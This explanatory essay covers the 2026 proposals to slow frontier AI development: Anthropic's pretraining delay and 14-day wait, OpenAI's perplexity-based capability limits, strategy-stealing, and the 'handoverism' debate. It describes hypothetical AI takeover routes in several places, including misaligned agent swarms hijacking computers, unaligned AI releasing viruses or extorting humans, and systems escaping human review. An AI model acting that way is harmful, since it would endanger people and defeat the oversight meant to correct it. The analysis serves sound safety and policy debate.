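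Judging by published scores, OpenAI seems to have fallen slightly behind Anthropic. In early September, GPT-6 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. By 19 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and one point ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The gap with Anthropic could easily have opened without any pause. If the pause did cause it, the setback was small, since OpenAI skipped a release but had a better model on the market by November.

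But it is easier for a developer to slow down after its own agents have attacked somebody than when nothing has gone wrong. A company that carried on after an attack would risk lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, so it might pause even if it cared only about profit.

### Agreement in September

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI models to be improved more slowly. He argued that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

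He thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can tell researchers far more about what goes wrong. He didn't propose to stop training them. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

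1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

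Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and the companies' next actions were mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that investors also discourage slowing down. AI stocks fell in the week of the essay, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November, raising $81 billion.

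The companies soon made their promises on outside scrutiny more formal. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

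Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The public therefore has to trust the evaluators' conclusions, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its November report. This is still much better than having to trust the company alone.

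### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei reported that Anthropic had since put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

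The delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed the full use of one frontier model inside the company. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and will keep them on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

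Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

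A fixed wait would matter most when progress is fastest. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. Ten models then take about 360 days in total, and the last takes less than nine hours. If each model has to wait 14 days before it may help build the next, the nine waits add 126 days. Waits of 60 days add 540, so the ten models take almost two and a half years. More importantly, people then always have at least 60 days to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

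In practice a wait would slow development less than this, because older models could go on helping with the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from a model developed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Length of wait | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
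|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, and they assume that developers keep to the wait throughout. For the longer wait, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland's group expects Anthropic's six-week delay to matter much less. The group's model predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

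That estimate makes the delay look less useful, but also less of a sacrifice. If six weeks without pretraining set Anthropic back by only a few days, it gave up little of its lead. If Anthropic lost a large part of its lead, the world also gained more time. Either way, the 18,000 repairs could be worth having, since stolen weights would let a less careful developer catch up overnight.

There is little sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding caution.

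### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) doesn't think a careful developer has to lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

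His most specific evidence comes from hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The spread of outside evaluators fits his account quite well, because Anthropic committed first, OpenAI promised to match it, and the accord then called for something similar from the whole industry. But recruits can put pressure on a company only over things they can see, such as whether it admits evaluators. They can't easily tell whether it stopped a training run when it should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may cite a practice just to please Anthropic, which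 would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in front, because a developer in second place could move more slowly if it can spread good practice almost as well.

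Amodei's other reason for not stopping is that somebody worse might win. Roger Dearnaley, a reader who replied to StanislavKrym, illustrates this argument with numbers. Suppose Anthropic expects an 80% chance that things go well if it builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if anybody else does. If racing gives Anthropic an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, compared with 60% if it alone stops, so by these numbers it should race.

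But a rival may believe the same about itself, in which case both will race and at least one is wrong. Both would still prefer an agreement to go slowly if that raised the probability to, say, 90% whoever won. So the argument supports racing only while no agreement is available, and it gives every developer a reason to want one. Amodei's public position is consistent with this, since he asks for a law that would bind Anthropic and its rivals.

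### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It worried that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control, and complained that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going beyond each limit, and the test for the first limit would be monitorability. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being at a disadvantage.

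To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model reads text in fragments called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then

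log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in the next, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reported scores for its own models on its internal code. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms, as in the formula:

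| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What models could do at that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Make good use of written reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small, but they came with substantial new abilities. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. He thinks AI could discover many better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to commit to a limit they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading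 a model's chain of thought.

Perplexity stays useful for longer than ordinary tests, which the best models soon pass almost perfectly. It also measures progress however the developer achieved it, whereas a limit on computing power would miss a discovery that let developers train a much better model on the same machines.

### Faults in the yardstick

Pachocki himself lists several problems. Developers test their models on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for each. A model that divides the passage into 125 tokens scores 0.80, and one that divides it into 160 tokens scores 0.63. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's,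 so they would appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would easily correct this. The difference in texts is harder to correct, because OpenAI is unlikely to let rivals test their models on its private code. An independent body might have to keep a secret collection of texts and test every developer's models on it.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Writing out a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have stopped almost none of that progress. The scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz reports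 that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve of scores may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

Developers could also cheat. Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. For example, a developer could train a model to be less sure about spacing and punctuation. If this divided the probability of the right token by 2.7 for one token in twenty, the score would rise from 0.68 to 0.73. This would put the model on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70, though it could still write programs as well as before. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

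Even an honest score is hard to interpret, because some of what people write is unpredictable and nobody knows what score a perfect model would get. If that score is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same improvement removes about a sixth. A limit chosen today could therefore turn out far too loose or far too strict. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

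Perplexity therefore seems useful as one warning among several, as OpenAI intends, but would be dangerous as the only one. The harder half of the proposal is judging whether a developer can monitor its model well enough to go on, and so far that has become more difficult with each generation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

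Rivals did not quickly follow OpenAI's example. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) said that Reuters' report on the proposal mentioned no response from other laboratories, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from any of them. Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a modest disadvantage because it gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

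### Unverifiable and self-serving?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay happened. The public never saw the original date in November and won't see when pretraining starts. A reader who replied to StanislavKrym wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway.

There is some evidence against this. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, had already told investors that the company delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The blog objects that the company presented the delay as a risk to investors before the sale and as leadership to everybody else afterwards. But a delay can be both, and the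 objection shows only that Anthropic made good use of the delay, not why it chose to delay.

The 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei doesn't say that anyone will log what a new model does in its first two weeks. Tech Trenches quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". METR's staff might be able to check both promises, since they have employee-like access. It would help if Anthropic asked them to and let them publish what they find.

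According to the same blog, Anthropic kept releasing its main products on schedule. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The delay will affect only later models, so any harm to Anthropic won't be fully visible until well into 2027.

Other critics fear the proposed law would reduce competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which spares small companies but not one trying to catch up. A newcomer would have to fund testing, evaluators and a long wait from a much smaller budget.

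This worry is fair when it concerns power and prices, but weaker as an argument about safety, because in most models of races fewer competitors means less pressure to cut corners. The charge that Anthropic wants lenient rules for itself has better support. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model under this bill, and it would have had to show an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

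Amodei's November proposals are stricter. He would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, whether the developer wants to sell it or only use it internally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. It isn't clear whether Anthropic changed its mind or is telling lawmakers and the public different things. The text of the next bill it supports should show which.

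### Google, China and the length of the lead

Google is the best test of whether a rival would take advantage of the others' caution. Its leadership had endorsed Amodei's call in September, and the company had signed the accord. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to the proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

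Google doesn't appear to have slowed its releases, though Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in November. Releases are weak evidence of how fast a company is training its next generation of models, and Google has published neither perplexity scores nor a comparable account of its delays. On the overall index, Google was still slightly behind both of the companies that had paused. So far, the harsher prediction that a developer will be overtaken if it slows down for a few weeks has not come true.

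Martin names no Chinese developers among those that endorsed a slowdown, and they have kept releasing models. In September, for example, Xiaomi released a new model whose weights anyone can download. After a summit that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but not on the pace of AI development.

How much this matters depends on how long alignment will take. Lifland writes that his group doesn't think anyone will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and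 then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it might be good to start with national rules. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He considers a 60-to-90-day wait a good first step but thinks it should be longer.

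Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But a slowdown in the United States alone might not gain the time he wants. In September he hoped for "an extra year or two" to advance alignment. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using the whole lead would therefore rarely gain more than one of those two years, and would leave China level at the end. He wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead. If they don't lengthen it enough, even his more optimistic plan needs China's cooperation.

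## Could careful AI systems hold their ground against careless ones?

Even if a slowdown lasted long enough to produce aligned systems, some developers would probably still build careless ones. Both kinds would compete for money, computing power and political influence. Hendrycks expects selection to favour the careless systems. The main counterargument is that aligned systems could use any strategy that works for their rivals.

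### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI systems control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group is as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry every party has the same expected share, and people keep 99% on average.

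The argument assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy as though she had gone second. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy. This proof works because both players have the same moves available, but people and an unaligned AI might not.

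The 99% figure is also only an average. If one side eventually takes everything, a 99% chance that people win and a 1% chance that they lose everything would satisfy the assumption. But people might do better than 99%, because a large majority could agree to shut the unaligned systems down.

### Costs that fade and costs that compound

The assumption fails if alignment fails, since an unaligned AI could then think of things that people's own systems couldn't or wouldn't. Christiano discusses ten other ways it could fail. Several arise because serving human values is harder than ignoring them. People need food and breathable air, and want to enjoy some of their wealth, whereas a careless AI could put all its resources into growing.

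This difference may matter less than it seems. Suppose that both sides' resources grow by 50% a year, that people start with 99 units and the unaligned AI with 1, and that people use up 5 units at the start of every year on things the AI doesn't need. Because this spending stays fixed while resources grow, its long-run effect is the same as losing 15 units at the start, and people's share settles at 84/85, or 98.8%. But if a precaution instead lowers people's growth from 50% to 40% a year, the loss compounds, and the unaligned AI catches up after about 67 years.

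Christiano makes a similar point about people who care less about the distant future than an AI does. He says they may give the AI a one-time advantage, but this doesn't change the basic dynamics. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had cared more about the long term.

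Human oversight is a cost that can compound. Suppose a careful system asks a person to review a share *f* of its decisions, each review takes time *h*, and the machine needs time *m* for a decision. Compared with a rival that asks nobody, it takes longer by a factor of

1 + *f* × *h* / *m*

If a decision and a review each take a minute and people review every decision, the careful system takes twice as long as a rival without review. If the machines become ten times faster, the careful system takes 11 times as long, because each review still takes a minute. Reviewing only 1% of decisions would reduce that to 1.1 times as long, but if the machines then became another hundred times faster, it would be 11 times again. To keep the slowdown constant, the share of decisions people review has to shrink as fast as the machines speed up. Adding reviewers can help when decisions are independent, but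 not when each decision has to wait for the previous one.

Dai's main objection is that a corrigible system respects its user's decisions, including the bad ones, so it will do worse than a system that understands her goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Some of the best strategies may also be too subtle for her to understand, so she couldn't ask her AI to copy them.

Christiano answered that the user would ask the system to make money and keep her in control of it, or to acquire influence she can use later, rather than give an instruction like "start a car company". Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses, a narrow one when he argued that such systems are safe and a much broader one when he argued that they could compete. Christiano said that he meant what the user would want on reflection, and added that she might not be able to tell for herself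 whether she was in control.

His answer deals with competition, but it gives the system a lot of discretion. The user no longer checks the strategy, so she depends on the system's judgment about which resources will be useful to her and what counts as her being in control. This is safe if the system is aligned, as the argument assumes, but she would be unlikely to notice if it weren't.

### Attacks that cannot be copied

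Some strategies work for only one side. A machine that doesn't need living people could release a lethal virus, but people couldn't win by doing the same, because the virus wouldn't harm the machine. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons among the areas where AI might have an advantage over humanity. Christiano now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He mainly worries that training will produce misaligned systems, so his estimate isn't evidence about what would happen if aligned systems already held most of the world's resources.

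Having far more resources may not protect people if attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Suppose they spread their 99 units evenly over 200 targets, such as power stations and laboratories. Each target then has about half a unit of protection, so an attacker who uses one unit against a single target has about twice the resources of its defenders.

Software is easier to defend in one respect, because engineers can fix a flaw once and copy the fix to every machine, whereas guards and vaccine doses can't be copied so easily. Engineers can also search their own code for flaws before they release it. If careless systems mainly attacked software, the larger side could therefore keep much of its advantage, provided its fixes arrived in time.

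Threats are a further problem, because Taylor's argument assumes that any influence one side loses, the other gains, whereas a threat to destroy things could leave everybody worse off. Suppose people have 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI has 1, and the AI threatens to destroy 50 of theirs unless they hand over 10. If they think it more than 20% likely to carry out the threat, they lose less on average by giving in. The AI would then have 11% of the resources, up from 1%. People could refuse on principle to discourage further threats, but that is dangerous when the threat is to kill people. They may also be unable to threaten the AI in return, if it cares about little that they could destroy.

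Finally, people might give their resources away. Christiano is particularly concerned that some will entrust them to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is worse for everyone else than if those people had stopped competing, because the unaligned side gains their resources. Aligned systems could advise against it, but their owners may not ask or may not listen.

### How long does a lead last?

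If careful developers have the best systems, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. The time it takes open-weight models, which anyone can download, to catch up with the best systems gives a rough idea of how long that advantage lasts. Open-weight models aren't all careless, but users can train away their safeguards, and developers can't recall the copies.

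Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Suppose a new frontier model finds a flaw on its first day, and owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. A quarter of the computers will still be vulnerable if open-weight models catch up after four months, and about 9% if they catch up after seven. If the developer spends the first two months testing the model before defenders may use it, those figures rise to 50% and 18%. Testing before release can therefore use up much of the time the lead gives defenders, unless they get early access to the model.

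The lag also changes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that by 19 November the Artificial Analysis index showed a very large gap between open and closed models, and that no open model was in the same class as Anthropic's Fable. Governments are unlikely to lengthen the lag by banning open weights soon. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies have urged Washington not to restrict them, and Axios reports that Amodei says he has never advocated a ban. An American ban also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

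Even seven months is too short for some repairs. At the start of December, American security agencies and eight large technology companies called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption, after recent advances in breaking codes and computer systems. Replacing encryption means changing browsers, banking systems and many devices that rarely receive updates. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means, so a later repair won't protect those messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had considered, some of which could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead.

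### Ending the competition

A developer or government with a large enough lead could try to end the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, and it could forbid careless systems everywhere. That would remove both the pressure to race and selection among rivals.

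Dai suggested that if strategy-stealing doesn't work, it would make more sense either to seek an advantage big enough to take over the world and prevent any unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to cooperate in preventing it.

The objection is that whoever can suppress every careless system can also suppress everyone else. Bostrom himself recognised that if a singleton has bad values or makes a serious mistake, no rival is left to resist or correct it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a singleton has a 20% chance of turning out badly and that competition carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. Competition would take about 22 years to become as dangerous, so the singleton might be the better choice over a century, but only if the annual risk doesn't fall and people have no safer way to reduce it. In practice, the group hoping to rule would probably be the one estimating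 these risks, and it would be inclined to trust itself.

Automation could make it easier to abuse such power. *liberty by design up to speed version*, a text on AI and political power, says that companies, governments and armies now need human labour, so people can make an institution fail by leaving it. If machines did the work, its leaders would no longer need to worry about people leaving. AI aligned only with those leaders would not solve this problem.

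Amodei told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology just as easily as one company could. As quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he preferred some kind of oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to set up. This would spread the power more widely, but it might come too late to prevent a race already under way.

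In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz describes a more limited proposal from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. People would use AI monitoring to keep control of aligned systems, and use those systems to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Nobody would have to rule everything, but the aligned systems would need to stay ahead. Barak thinks that on the current path people will quickly lose control. His plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce.

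### Losing influence without a defeat

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could also lose their influence even if every AI does what its owner wants. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

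For example, companies might replace most of their staff with AI because their competitors are doing so. The government would then collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that own the AI. When those companies asked for a new power station or a weaker labour law, ministers would find it harder to refuse them than to refuse voters. Citizens could still vote, but they would get their news and much of their advice from systems those companies run. This could all happen without anyone building a misaligned AI or planning to take power.

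David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that aligning AI with its operators' goals would not prevent this. He also expects communication between machines to shape culture. The strategy-stealing assumption offers little protection here, because aligned systems might hold all the world's resources and still exclude people from decisions about how to use them.

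One reason to doubt the argument is that some people keep political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do well in many democracies, although most no longer work. But they live among workers and soldiers whom the government still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear what would happen if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. People could also use the law to protect themselves, for example by owning shares in AI companies or reserving certain decisions for elected officials. They would have to agree on these measures while they still had the power to impose them, and countries that adopted them might worry about falling behind countries that didn't.

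### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026 this possibility became the subject of a public argument about whether AI developers intend to hand control to machines. On 11 November Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. He said he could see no alternative to an AI permanently ruling humanity once superintelligence exists. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. After only three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had found that this way of thinking was not unusual there. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, credits a 16 November post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley with introducing many more people to the word "handoverism".

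The participants don't all define handoverism the same way. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity *should* give ultimate control to an all-powerful AI. Parekh defines it as the belief that humanity *will or should* hand over control. The employee whom Teslo met thought handover would happen but didn't want it to. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but that figure depends heavily on whether it includes people who, like the employee, expect handover but don't want it.

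Some people seem to welcome the idea. According to Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Because this claim depends on those conditions, someone could agree with Alexander and still refuse to hand anything to a system whose benevolence nobody can verify. Zhou dislikes the idea of a world in which AI does everything essential, even if it looks after people well.

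Competition may lead people to hand control to AI even if they don't want AI to rule. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations have succeeded in recent decades by betting on machines. He says they end up giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals. Years earlier, Christiano described the underlying choice in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow, people can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things AI could do. A careful laboratory that always refuses may lose to one that approves.

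The leaders of rival companies began to distance themselves from handover. Earlier in November, Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a handover of society to AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports. Three days later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic think a superintelligent AI should eventually make some of humanity's decisions. The story also mentioned an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free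 Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

Amodei replied at length the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said turning government over to AI would be a terrible idea. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he thinks the same is true of rule by AI.

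He distinguished this from letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That could save many lives, but he would limit it in some areas. AI that builds its successors too autonomously might improve faster than people can control, and people may be unable to trust its alignment research. Some uses could destroy jobs too quickly, and people may prefer to do certain things themselves. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* summarises his conclusion that governments, society, companies and individuals should each make some of the decisions about how much autonomy AI gets.

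He also accused other AI executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The challenge seems fair, but it also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times points out that the company's share prospectus says each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

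Not everybody believed Amodei's reply. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. In late 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives and safety are at stake. But predicting that AI will lead doesn't mean endorsing it, and the February remark could mean letting a machine fly an aeroplane rather than run a country. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found that the reply matched Amodei's other public statements. He was less sure what democratic control of a superintelligence would mean in practice.

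The reply is more convincing about what Amodei wants than about how to get it. Saying that self-determination matters more than efficiency won't preserve self-determination for long if a company or country that keeps people in charge loses to one that doesn't. Amodei's position therefore seems to depend on legal limits that also bind competitors. Obsolete gives an example of the difficulty from Anthropic, where Amodei has suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out its values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are too slow. The same article argues that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such AI at all.

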